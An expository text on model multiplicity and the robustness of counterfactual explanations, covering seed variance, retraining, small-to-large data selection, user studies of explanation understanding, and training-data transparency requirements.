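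This matters little for predicting how a new model will perform, provided it comes from the same sort of laboratories as the old ones. But a developer deciding how much code to include needs to know what effect code has, and Liu and colleagues say that only experiments can establish that. They ran a few experiments, training models with 460 million parameters on different mixtures of text for 10 billion tokens each. The results largely agreed with the regression. About 8% code was best for language tasks alone, and 15–25% was best for language and programming together. The claim about code is therefore causal for small models early in training, but still a prediction for large ones. The result for web text was less clear. Accuracy on the truthfulness benchmark fell as the share of web pages rose, as predicted, but on a more sensitive measure the model trained on 50% web pages did slightly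 better than the one trained on 30%.

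## Tests of whether an answer holds for other models

Liu and colleagues tested their finding about code on small models early in training, so a developer who relies on it must assume it also holds for much larger ones. A refused applicant who spends a year following a lender's advice makes a similar assumption, because the lender may have a new model by the time she reapplies. Researchers can test these assumptions by training many models and checking whether the answer holds for each.

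### Equally accurate models with opposite advice

Suppose a lender has two models that consider only an applicant's income and number of credit cards. Each model sets a minimum income for approval:

| Credit cards | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £35,000 | £25,000 |
| 2 | £30,000 | £30,000 |
| 3 | £25,000 | £35,000 |

The lender tests both models on 100 past customers. Ninety have two cards, so the models agree about them, and both get 80 of them right. The other ten have one card or three, and incomes of at least £25,000 but less than £35,000. The models disagree about all ten, and each gets five right, so both models are 85% accurate overall.

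Someone with two cards and an income of £28,000 now applies, and both models refuse her. If the distance measure treats one card as a smaller change than £2,000 of income, her nearest counterfactual is to get a third card under model A and to give one up under model B. Either change would leave her £7,000 short under the other model. The global question of whether extra cards count against applicants also has opposite answers, no for model A and yes for model B. But both models would approve her if she earned £2,000 more.

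In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman named the existence of many equally good models for the same data the Rashomon effect, after a film whose characters give conflicting accounts of the same events. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) gives the usual definitions. If R̂(h) is the error rate of model h on the data and h₀ is the model in use, the Rashomon set contains every model of the chosen type for which

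R̂(h) < R̂(h₀) + ε.

Predictive multiplicity exists if some model in this set predicts differently from h₀ on at least one input. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) measured it for models that predict reoffending, with ε set to one percentage point. Switching to a single alternative model could change the prediction for 17% of people, and 44% would get a different prediction from at least one model in the set. On a dataset about violent reoffending, 72.9% of African-Americans received conflicting predictions, compared with only 37.2% of Caucasians.

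*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a related problem. It calls a way of producing models underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. These models can behave very differently in use, where the inputs may be of another kind. The lender's test included few people with one card or three, so it showed almost nothing about the effect of the number of cards. That would matter for the lender's predictions if it expanded to a region where most people have three cards. It matters for counterfactual explanations even without such a change, because they often concern combinations of features that are rare in the data.

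### Counterfactual explanations after retraining

A counterfactual explanation can fail because the lender updates its model, or because the lender could just as well have chosen another model. The survey *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (2024) treats these as separate problems, but the basic test for both is to find a counterfactual with one model and enter it into others.

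Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, tested whether counterfactuals found for one model hold for another, using linear models and random forests on two credit datasets. Two of their three methods look for the smallest change to a record. The third searches only among records that resemble real ones, using a neural network trained to compress and reconstruct such records. In almost every comparison between models of similar accuracy, the third method's counterfactuals held for the other model more often.

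For example, one refused applicant had made three payments 30–59 days late and four over 90 days late. A smallest-change method suggested one fewer payment 30–59 days late and two additional payments 60–89 days late, which relied on a quirk of the model used to generate the suggestion. The third method suggested no late payments at all and a slightly higher income, which would help him under almost any accurate credit model. This is a much larger change, though, and the realistic counterfactuals required larger changes on both datasets.

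Neural networks can be less stable still. For each of six datasets, Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, found counterfactuals for one network and tested them on 100 networks with other seeds. They also tested them on 100 networks that had the same initial weights as the original but had each trained without one randomly chosen record. The table shows how many counterfactuals failed, first for a method that looks for the smallest change and then for the researchers' own method, Stable Neighbor Search:

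| Dataset | Smallest change: one record removed | Smallest change: new seed | Stable search: one record removed | Stable search: new seed | Cost of stable search relative to smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 36% | 56% | 0% | 6% | 1.4 times |
| Taiwanese Credit | 27% | 72% | 0% | 4% | 1.8 times |
| HELOC | 55% | 61% | 0% | 0% | 16 times |
| Seizure | 64% | 77% | 2% | 13% | 1.2 times |
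| Cardiotocography | 48% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 3.5 times |
| Warfarin dosing | 35% | 30% | 0% | 0% | 1.7 times |

The failures after removing one record show that almost any change to the training can move the boundary between the two outputs a little. A search for the smallest counterfactual change stops just past that boundary, so a slight movement is enough to undo the result. Since the researchers chose the removed record at random, the failures don't show that it was important.

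It would seem to follow that a longer step is safer. In a linear model it is, because there is only one boundary and a longer step leads further away from it. In a neural network, the step may lead towards another boundary. In Black and colleagues' experiments, the cost of a counterfactual explained between 1% and 17% of the variation in how often it failed, depending on the dataset. Stable Neighbor Search therefore doesn't simply go further. Starting from an ordinary counterfactual, it looks within a fixed distance for the x′ that maximises

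∫₀¹ σ(tx′) dt,

where σ is the model's confidence in the desired output. This is the average confidence along a straight line from the all-zero input to x′. It tends to be high where the model is confident and its confidence doesn't change abruptly.

Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, compared eight kinds of change to a small neural network. For each kind, they made 25 altered versions of each of five networks on four datasets. They first measured how many predictions on test data changed:

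| Change | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|
| Retraining on a random resample of the data | 4.9% |
| Different width or depth | 4.7% |
| New seed | 4.6% |
| Reversing 1–10% of the training labels | 3.7% |
| Different training settings | 3.1% |
| Adding data | 2.2% |
| Deleting 1–10% of the data | 1.9% |
| Small random changes to the weights | 0.95% |

A new seed changed more than twice as many predictions as deleting up to a tenth of the data did. The result for width and depth is weak evidence about the effect of architecture, because a network of a different shape also needs new initial weights, which alone could account for nearly all of the 4.7%.

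Even the largest of these changes left about 95% of predictions unchanged, but counterfactuals failed far more often. Averaged over the eight kinds of change, between 32% and 48% of the counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' method failed, depending on the dataset. An auditor who found that two models make the same prediction for 95% of applicants could therefore be badly wrong to assume that applicants would get the same advice from both.

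### The price of advice that lasts

Several methods look for counterfactuals that will survive a change of model. BetaRCE trains a set of models, 32 in this benchmark, and looks for an input that a large majority of such models would probably accept. RobX uses only the current model. It adds small random changes to a proposed counterfactual, checks whether the model's output stays favourable and steady, and if not moves the counterfactual towards a similar approved case in the training data. Kostrzewa and Zięba's results show how many counterfactuals survived and how large the changes were, using distances scaled by each feature's spread:

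| Dataset | Wachter: survived | Wachter: distance | BetaRCE: survived | BetaRCE: distance | RobX: survived | RobX: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 68% | 1.16 | 97% | 1.86 | 99.9% | 1.92 |
| Diabetes | 59% | 0.45 | 99% | 1.13 | 100% | 1.36 |
| Wine quality | 60% | 0.31 | 97% | 0.53 | 99.9% | 0.80 |
| HELOC | 52% | 0.44 | 98% | 0.92 | 100% | 0.96 |

Advice that nearly always held for other models required changes 1.6 to 3 times as large. The experiments used small networks and numerical features, and allowed every feature to change, so the increase could be quite different for real applicants.

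Some methods offer a mathematical guarantee, but only for a specified class of models. APΔS, for example, guarantees with high probability that a counterfactual will remain valid after small random changes to the weights. On the breast cancer data, 94% of its counterfactuals remained valid after such changes, but only 11% did after retraining with a new seed. Kostrzewa and Zięba also widened the permitted changes until they were as large as the differences between independently trained networks. The method then found no counterfactual for any of the 15 requests they tried on each of two datasets. Networks can make similar predictions with very different weights, so the class of all networks within that distance includes many that no training run would produce.

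*Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) objects to making applicants do more so that advice stays valid after retraining, when the lender could keep it valid itself. When the lender retrains, it can usually choose among several equally accurate models. If it has told people to get a third card, it can choose a model that approves those who did. Predictive multiplicity then helps the applicant, although she has to trust the lender to make that choice.

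Advice can also alter the next model by changing the people it trains on. Suppose thousands of applicants get a third card on model A's advice, but the card doesn't make them more able to repay. A model trained on their records may learn that a third card barely predicts repayment, and refuse others who followed the same advice. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) defines a standard that rules this out. The updated model must accept everyone the original model would accept once they had followed its advice, however much of the new training data comes from people who did so. Tests with new seeds can't show whether a method meets this standard, because they leave the applicants' behaviour unchanged.

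### What repeated training runs have in common

Few researchers can afford to train a language model many times, so some groups have published sets of repeated runs for others to study. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) provided 25 versions of BERT, an early language model, trained with different seeds. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine new runs to the existing one for each of five Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed determined the initial weights and how the training text was shuffled and divided.

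Accuracy on standard tests was mostly similar across the ten runs of each model. The runs also learned in much the same order. They began to give non-random answers after about 1,000 training steps, and the information about grammar and meaning in their internal activations had mostly settled by 10,000. *Logic Before Language* (2026) reports similar stability inside models from much shorter training runs with three seeds. The pattern of similarity between layers had a correlation of about 0.99 between seeds.

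Individual answers were much less stable. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c),

where p is the share of questions to which two models give the same answer and c is the share expected by chance. By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. If chance agreement is 25%, as with four equally likely options, this means that two runs gave the same answer to about 62% of the questions. They differed on more than a third, even though their accuracy was about the same.

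Training loss suddenly spiked in two of the 50 runs. Both were among the ten runs of the 410-million-parameter model, and they ended up less accurate than the other eight. An average over all ten describes neither the eight normal runs nor the two bad ones. A researcher who had trained only one model, with one of those two seeds, could easily have blamed its poor performance on the training data.

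Measures of gender bias also varied widely between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the tests are the cause rather than the models, because some tests have few questions or poor ones. Biderman and colleagues had similar doubts about one of the tests in their pronoun experiment. Repeated runs alone can't identify the cause, since an unreliable test and a real difference between models can both produce a wide spread.

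Larger models may be more consistent in some respects. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of models with different seeds. The models first became more alike and then diverged sharply. All but the smaller models then slowly converged again, and larger models did so faster. The models agreed more on common words and function words such as "the" than on rare words and content words.

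However, a model's size doesn't make its test scores stable. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in accuracy between random seeds for models with 1.3 billion parameters, even when the training data was in the same order. HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of a text, was among the few relatively stable measures.

### Properties of one model and properties of a recipe

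These results support a distinction between properties of one model and properties of a recipe. A property of one model is a fact about a particular f, such as its answer to a certain exam question or the smallest change that would get one applicant a loan. Properties of a recipe describe the distribution of models that T(A, D, s) produces as the seed s varies, and they include the average accuracy of a Pythia model and the chance that a run will fail.

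A counterfactual can belong to the recipe too. Kostrzewa and Zięba define the robustness of a changed input x′ as the probability that it gets the desired output from a model f drawn from a stated distribution Q:

R(x′) = Pr[f(x′) = y′], with f drawn from Q.

Robustness resembles coverage, but is measured over models instead of people. If Q consists of models trained with the same recipe but different seeds, a value near 1 means the counterfactual holds for almost every model the recipe produces. In the loan example, if Q is split equally between models A and B, "get a third card" has a robustness of 0.5 and "earn £2,000 more" has a robustness of 1.

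A property of one model is real even if other models don't share it. If a model refused someone because of her race, that doesn't become acceptable just because the same training procedure would usually have produced a fairer model. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that she may even have grounds to challenge the decision if an equally accurate model would have approved her.

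The measured effect of a change in training can also depend on the random seed, so it may not recur when the training is repeated. Two studies from 2026 tested "pre-pretraining", in which a language model first trains on an artificial language, such as sequences of matching brackets, before it sees ordinary text. In one of them, *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, pre-pretraining raised the average score on a set of tests by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points with three seeds, while scores without it differed by only 0.5 points between seeds. On a test of grammar, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a researcher who used only one seed could have found either harm or benefit.

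*Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) measured how efficiently models with 154 million parameters learned from text in several languages. In some set-ups, pre-pretraining helped in one run and hurt in another, but in one set-up it gave consistent gains. Whether its effect was stable therefore depended on the measure and the recipe.

### From small models to large ones

Developers often test training data on small models before they spend money on a large one. This works only if the data has a similar effect on the large model, which may not always be true because the effect can depend on the model's architecture.

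In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained models of various sizes on ten different selections of text, including books, Wikipedia and scientific articles. They checked whether the selections that gave small models a low loss on a test did the same for a model with 760 million parameters. The losses of models with 57 million parameters, which used 175 times less computation, were generally highly correlated with those of the large model. This held even on some tests where the small models' answers were no better than guesses, because the loss depends on the probabilities they give to the right answers, which can rise before the models choose those answers more often.

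The smallest models, which used 370 times less computation, were still good guides on four of the six tests, but poorer ones on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both test question answering. Results for individual questions also carried over less well on SQuAD than on HellaSwag. Because the ten selections were very different, the study is more useful for choosing between kinds of text than for estimating the effect of removing a few documents.

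Khaddaj and colleagues also tested data attribution across sizes, using image classifiers. They calculated attribution scores with small networks and used those scores to predict how the largest network would respond to different subsets of the training data. On ImageNet, the linear datamodeling score fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 when the small network had a thousandth of the large one's parameters. Small networks were almost as good as the large one for this purpose, but even 0.21 is a low score.

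*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether small models can guide developers' choice of training data for a large one. The researchers trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 versions of the training data, which differed in their sources, filtering and removal of duplicates. They used three seeds for each combination, but stopped most of the second and third runs early to save computation. For each of the 300 possible pairs of versions, they checked whether the version that was better for a small model was also better for the largest model, whose results were averaged over its three seeds.

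Choosing by the results of models with 150 million parameters gave the right version in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Computation in this study grows with the square of model size, so each small run took only about 2% as much as a large one. This makes small runs useful to a developer with many options to screen. But about 60 choices out of 300 are still wrong, so someone who needs to know the effect of one particular filter can't rely on the small model alone.

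The method worked much better on some tests than on others. Small models were useful guides for ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, using 100,000 times less computation than the full experiment. For BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, predictions were little better than guesses until the researchers used partly trained copies of the largest models. A test is easier to predict when scores differ clearly between versions of the data but not between seeds. For some versions, the largest models' scores had a standard deviation of up to two points between seeds on most tests, which can hide a small difference between versions of the data.

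A better measure can make small models more useful for predicting how large ones compare. Small models solve almost no programming problems, so their accuracy can't be used to tell which data is better for programming. Magnusson and colleagues instead measured the probability that small models gave to the correct solution, and could then predict about 80% of the comparisons between large models. This measure did not work for two mathematics tests.

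An answer measured accurately on small models can still be wrong for large ones. One version of the data can be better at small sizes and another at large sizes, so the effect of switching between them changes sign. Magnusson and colleagues observed many such crossovers, though they found it hard to distinguish real ones from noise. Comparing models of a single small size cannot reveal a crossover at a larger size. Extrapolating from several sizes could in principle, but none of the eight extrapolation methods Magnusson and colleagues tried led to better decisions than single-size comparisons using the same amount of computation.

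Larger models also seem to draw on different documents than smaller ones. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* compares the training texts that most influenced an AI assistant's answer to a question about changing its own design. For a model with 810 million parameters, most of these texts merely shared words with the question and answer. For one with 52 billion, they were about related subjects, such as how to choose the goals of an advanced AI system. These influences were estimated without retraining the models, but they suggest that a small model could correctly identify the better of two data sources and still be a poor guide to which documents shaped a particular answer from a larger model. Khaddaj and colleagues' results don't rule this out, because their largest language model was smaller than both of these.

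## Studies of what people infer from counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation can be true of a model, and of many similar models, and still not help anyone answer a question about the whole model. People have to work out what the explanation implies about other inputs, and they can get this wrong. Experiments with people can show how often this happens, but few methods have been tested this way. *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (Warren, Keane and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2021 review which found that researchers had tested only about 7% of counterfactual methods directly with users.

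In many of the experiments, participants see a series of cases with the model's outputs and some explanations, then predict the outputs for new cases without help. Their score measures how well they have learned the model's general behaviour. Researchers often also measure felt understanding by asking participants how well they think they understand the model or how helpful they found the explanations.

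### Learning a model from explained cases

*Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 45 people without diabetes imagined being patients with an app that advised a higher or lower dose of insulin than usual. They saw its advice in 18 situations, each described by three factors such as temperature, planned exercise and hours of sleep. One group also got rules that gave the threshold at which the advice would have changed, another got pairs of past situations, one on each side of the threshold, and a third got no explanations. The rules and the pairs were both counterfactual in form, because they contrasted the actual advice with what the app would have advised in other circumstances.

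Participants then predicted the advice in 30 new situations and picked the factor that decided it. People who had seen rules were better at picking the factor, but neither rules nor examples significantly improved predictions of the advice. This is surprising, because the app followed only six simple thresholds and the rules stated them outright. But with about 15 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement. The task may also have been too intuitive, because people without explanations already picked the right factor nearly 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Even so, most participants who had received explanations said afterwards that they found them difficult to apply to new situations.

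In a second experiment, 45 other people made their own decisions with help from an app that was wrong a third of the time. Those who saw explanations followed its advice more often than those who didn't, but their decisions were not significantly more accurate.

### Knowledge of the model and knowledge of the subject

People may predict a model's outputs well because they know the subject, even if they have learned nothing about the model. In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, Celar and Byrne (2023) used two imaginary apps that help to separate knowledge of the subject from knowledge of the model. One app judged whether people were over the legal alcohol limit for driving, based on their weight, gender, number of drinks, drinking time and whether they had eaten. The other used the same numbers and logic to judge whether chemicals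 were safe, but with labels such as "pH" and "exposure duration", which most people have few expectations about.

In the first of four experiments, 177 people saw 16 explained cases from one of the apps and predicted its decisions in 16 new ones. Half read counterfactual explanations, for example that Zoe would have been over the limit if she had drunk more. The others read causal explanations with the same content, such as that Zoe was under the limit because she drank little. People rated the counterfactuals as more helpful, but those who read them didn't predict the app's decisions more accurately. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much either kind helped.

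In the second experiment, 173 other people decided whether they themselves would be prepared to drive or to handle the chemical. Here counterfactuals did lead to slightly more accurate decisions, though they were better than causal explanations for only eight of the 16 cases and worse for six. Counterfactuals worked better when the person was under the limit or the chemical was safe, and causal explanations worked better when the person was over the limit or the chemical was unsafe. In both situations, the more effective explanation mentioned the bad outcome. Celar and Byrne suggest that mentioning the bad outcome is what engages people. If so, the content of an explanation may matter more than its counterfactual form.

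The last two experiments repeated the first two with apps that always made the wrong decision and gave explanations consistent with that decision. The table shows how often people's answers agreed with the app. Guessing would give 50% agreement.

| Task | App's decisions | Alcohol app | Chemical app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the app's decision | Right | 66% | 56% |
| Make one's own decision | Right | 63% | 57% |
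| Predict the app's decision | Wrong | 42% | 52% |
| Make one's own decision | Wrong | 43% | 53% |

People who predicted the wrong alcohol app's decisions did worse than chance, evidently because they relied on what they knew about alcohol instead of what they had seen the app do. If people had used only that knowledge, their 66% score on the right app would have become 34% on the wrong one, which reversed every decision. They scored 42%, so they had probably learned something about the app, but not much. Averaging the scores for the right and wrong apps roughly cancels the effect of prior beliefs and gives 54% for alcohol. The average for chemicals is also 54%, only four points better than guessing.

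These tests were difficult because every case was close to the legal limit and the explanations gave only the direction of a change for most features. But they show why a high score in a familiar subject is weak evidence that explanations have taught people about a model. An auditor who expects lenders to prefer high incomes will correctly predict many decisions by an ordinary lender's model without any explanations, and may fail to notice when a model behaves unusually.

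### Felt and measured understanding

In the first insulin experiment, people who saw rules had a stronger sense of understanding the app than people who saw no explanations, but they were not significantly better at predicting its advice. Across all participants, felt understanding and correct predictions were practically uncorrelated (−0.007). Celar and Byrne mention a similar result from an earlier experiment, in which counterfactual explanations produced more satisfaction and trust than causal ones but equally accurate predictions.

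Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, examined how people's sense that they understand a model changes when they have to use that understanding. Participants were given local attributions rather than counterfactuals. These attributions use Shapley values to split the difference between one borrower's predicted risk and the average predicted risk into a contribution from each of the borrower's features. But participants could also enter a hypothetical loan request and see the model's prediction, so they could produce their own counterfactuals.

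The model used seven features to predict the risk that a borrower would default. Forty people took part under the supervision of a researcher, and 107 crowd workers took part alone. They explored the explanations, wrote down how they thought the model worked, answered eight test questions, and then saw their results. These are their average ratings of their own understanding, on a scale from 1 to 7:

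| Stage | Supervised participants | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | (no rating) | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The supervised participants answered 2.85 of the eight questions correctly on average and the crowd workers 2.66, compared with 1.86 for guessing. Both groups had learned something, but less than they thought. The crowd workers' final rating was lower than the one they gave before seeing any explanations. The explanations didn't necessarily make people overconfident, since the crowd workers' first rating might also have fallen if they had taken the test then.

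Six of the supervised participants described their thoughts as they explored, which showed how some of the mistakes arose. They turned striking cases into general rules, such as that self-employed people in rural areas are high-risk, and overlooked other features that contributed to the result. Some assumed that a feature such as the number of dependents always pushed the risk in the same direction, and called the model illogical when they found exceptions. White and d'Avila Garcez objected that counterfactual explanations give isolated cases without a generalisation, but these participants made their own generalisations from individual cases, often wrongly. Readers of counterfactuals might well do the same, but this experiment did not test them separately.

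### One explanation for several similar cases

If people struggle to generalise from separate explanations, giving similar cases the same explanation might help. Warren and colleagues took this idea from focus groups with dairy farmers who were trying out a system that predicts disease. A farmer with five cows at risk could get a different target for each cow's white blood-cell count, or one target that would change the prediction for all five. The farmers thought a shared target would reveal more about patterns of illness in the herd.

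Warren and colleagues tested the idea on 207 people, using a model that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Their method finds the two features that most often change in separate counterfactuals for five similar people, then looks for new values of those features that reverse the prediction for as many of the five as possible. For example, all five might have earned more than $50,000 if they had worked 50 hours a week and had a bachelor's degree. Participants predicted the model's output for 40 people, seeing the correct answer and an explanation after each prediction. They then made predictions for 40 new people without any feedback. The results for the new people were:

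| Explanations | Correct predictions | Satisfaction score |
|---|---|---|
| Separate for each person | 81.6% | 26.6 |
| Shared by five similar people | 83.9% | 25.8 |
| Shared, with a hint that the person belongs to a group | 83.2% | 28.5 |

The largest difference in accuracy is 2.3 percentage points, or about one prediction in 40. The groups didn't differ significantly in overall accuracy or in how much they improved between the two phases. Warren and colleagues still call the benefit "modest but definite", based on a separate test that found an upward trend from separate explanations, to shared ones, to shared ones with a hint. That is a generous reading, particularly since average accuracy was slightly lower with the hint than without it. Satisfaction didn't differ significantly either, and the group with the highest accuracy had the lowest satisfaction score.

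Shared explanations may help more than the experiment showed. Participants were already right about 80% of the time in the first phase, so they had little room to improve. The cases also appeared in random order, which often separated the five people who shared an explanation. The effect may also have been small because the 40 new people were chosen at random and need not have resembled the groups in the first phase. An explanation that works for five similar people may be little help with anyone else's case.

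### Finding bias with a global summary

Rawal and Lakkaraju tested AReS, their method for summarising with if-then rules the changes that would get people a favourable decision, by asking 21 people to audit a model. The model required people of one race to change twice as many features as others. Participants saw either the AReS summary or an average of changes calculated separately for each person. They judged whether the model was biased against a racial group and, if so, described how. Another 36 people did the same for a neural network and a logistic regression model, which the researchers had also made biased.

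| Model | AReS: noticed bias | AReS: described it correctly | Averages: noticed bias | Averages: described it correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set of if-then rules | 90% | 70% | 20% | 0% |
| Neural network | 88.9% | 55.6% | 44.4% | 11.1% |
| Logistic regression | 88.9% | 66.7% | 88.9% | 44.4% |

Each group had only about ten people. The first model consisted of the same kind of rules that AReS produces, which probably made the summary unusually accurate. The descriptions are better evidence of understanding than the scores for noticing bias, because all three models were biased and someone who suspected every model would have got full marks.

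Part of AReS's advantage with the neural network in this comparison may also have come from more accurate explanations, rather than from giving a summary instead of separate explanations. The individual changes came from a method that approximates a complex model with a simpler one around each person, which can work badly. In Rawal and Lakkaraju's other experiments, only 10% of such changes reversed the output of a neural network trained on credit data. The averages were much more useful for logistic regression, which is simple enough to approximate well.

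A later experiment compared AReS with *GLOBE-CE*, which looks for one direction of change and measures how far each person has to move in that direction. Of the 24 participants, all with a background in AI, seven failed a question that checked whether they understood the necessary concepts. The final analysis covered eight people for each method. One of the models was the small decision tree described earlier, which was biased against women even though approval was harder to get, on average, for the refused men.

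Seven of the eight people who saw the AReS summary said there was a bias, but none described it correctly. With *GLOBE-CE*, seven noticed the bias and all seven described it correctly. The AReS summary showed the tree's bias against women but not how many refused people each rule applied to, so it misled participants about which group faced the larger changes. The *GLOBE-CE* explanation included those numbers. Even with small groups, a difference of seven to none is unlikely to be due to chance.

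The other model was biased against one of two groups defined by whether people were foreign workers. Only one person noticed this with AReS, and nobody described it correctly. With GLOBE-CE, five noticed it and four described it correctly. For this model, the AReS explanations were misleading because they used unnecessarily large changes, which distorted the difference between the groups. However, the difference between four correct descriptions and none is small enough that it could plausibly be due to chance.

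### Models and questions outside the experiments

All of these experiments used simple tables of features. The insulin app took nine features as input, three of which had no effect, and the alcohol app took five. People would probably find it harder to generalise about a model with hundreds of features, or about a language model, where it isn't clear what the features are.

Participants in the experiments also answered questions only about fixed models. No question was about training, such as whether a lender's model would still be biased if the lender had trained it on other records. Explanations of the existing model can't answer that. Researchers could easily add such a question, with "impossible to tell" among the answers, to find out whether people recognise this limit or mistake an explanation of what a model does for an explanation of how it came to do it.

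## The information a counterfactual answer must come with

The AReS summary of the biased decision tree misled its readers because it left out how many refused people each rule applied to. A global answer depends on more context of this sort than a local one. This table lists what each kind of answer should state:

| Kind of question | What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-model | Model version | An update can change the answer |
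| | Reference population | The same model can look harsher on one group of applicants than on another |
| | Permitted changes | Ruling out changes to race, for example, can hide the model's use of race |
| | Distance measure | It determines which change counts as the smallest |
| | Coverage | An average cost usually leaves out everyone for whom the change fails |
| Training | Full recipe | The same change can have a different effect with another architecture or procedure |
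| | Exact change and replacement | Removing records and swapping them for others are different experiments |
| | What stayed fixed | Anything else that changed could have caused the difference |
| | Number of seeds | A single pair of runs may differ by luck |
| | Behaviour measured | Two tests of "bias" can disagree |
| | Uncertainty | The true effect could be zero |
| Class | Architectures, datasets and model sizes tested | The answer may not hold outside that range |

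The requirements are cumulative. A training answer about a penalty for part-time work also needs a reference population, because someone has to measure the penalty on particular applicants. A class answer needs everything the same answer about one model or recipe would need. But an answer about a change chosen in advance doesn't need a distance measure, because nobody searched for the smallest change. If there was a search, the answer should include whether the search was exact.

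### A vague claim and a complete one

Suppose a newspaper reports that a bank's loan model "is biased because of its data". This combines a fixed-model claim, that the model is biased, with a training claim about the cause. An auditor with full access might replace it with this (the numbers are invented):

> Version 3.2 of the bank's model penalises part-time work. It approved 900 of the 2,000 part-time workers who applied in 2025. The auditor changed only the employment entry on all 2,000 applications, to "full-time". The model then approved 260 of the 1,100 people it had refused (a coverage of 24%) and refused 20 of the 900 it had approved, so the approval rate rose by 12 percentage points. Loans from 2015 cause much of the penalty that this training recipe produces. The bank trained a neural network with two hidden layers on 100,000 past loans, using the code and settings in the appendix.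 The auditor trained 20 networks on the same loans, and 20 more after replacing the 5,000 loans from 2015 with 5,000 unused loans from 2019, with the same architecture, settings and number of training steps. On the same 2,000 applications, the penalty averaged 11 points with the 2015 loans and 4 points without them, a retraining effect of 7 points' reduction (95% confidence interval 5.7 to 8.3).

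The interval depends on how much the penalty varies between seeds. If its standard deviation is 2 points in both sets of networks, the standard error of the difference is

√(2²/20 + 2²/20) ≈ 0.63 points,

and the interval extends about twice that far on either side of 7. With one network of each kind, the standard error would be 2.8 points. The auditor wouldn't even know that, because one run gives no information about the spread.

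The complete answer is less sweeping than the newspaper's claim. Four points of the penalty remain without the 2015 loans, which could come from other records, the architecture or the training procedure. The experiment also doesn't show why the 2015 loans matter, or whether the 2019 loans actively reduce the penalty. A penalty isn't necessarily unfair, and whether "biased" is the right word depends partly on how well part-time workers repay their loans, which neither experiment measured.

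The auditor could turn this into a class answer by repeating the training experiment with three architectures and three lenders' records. Suppose replacing the 2015 loans reduced the average penalty by 1 to 9 points in all nine combinations. The auditor could then report that range for those architectures and lenders, but the range would be little help in predicting the effect on a language model that reads applications as text.

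### What developers disclose

The bank has or could produce all the information in the auditor's answer. The developer of a large language model could too, but outsiders often can't get even basic facts about how such a model was made.

Wan, Klyman and colleagues score developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of transparency in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (December 2025). Several indicators correspond to entries in the table of requirements, including whether a developer describes its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it, releases its training code, and publishes a log of changes to the model. The 13 companies averaged 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Training data and training compute were among the topics companies disclosed least about.

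The fall from 58 is hard to interpret because the index changed. The researchers introduced new indicators and made some of the old ones stricter. They also added four companies, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without those four, the 2025 average would be about 49. But some of the decline is real. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computation it used for training, but it did not in 2025.

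A company can release a model's weights without disclosing how it produced them. According to the web page for Stanford CRFM's study *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all release weights but scored in the bottom half. Six other companies, including Google and OpenAI, got no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture.

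### The European template

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Developers must name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10% of the internet domains they collected data from, by amount of content. They must also describe any user data and AI-generated data. They don't have to give the exact mix of sources, and they report the amount of text as one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion.

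The Commission mainly aims to help people exercise legal rights, such as copyright and data protection, though it also mentions scientific research. The boxes are far too broad for a question about training. Maynard, who compares the summaries on a personal blog, found that Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5 and an open model with three billion parameters all fall in the top box.

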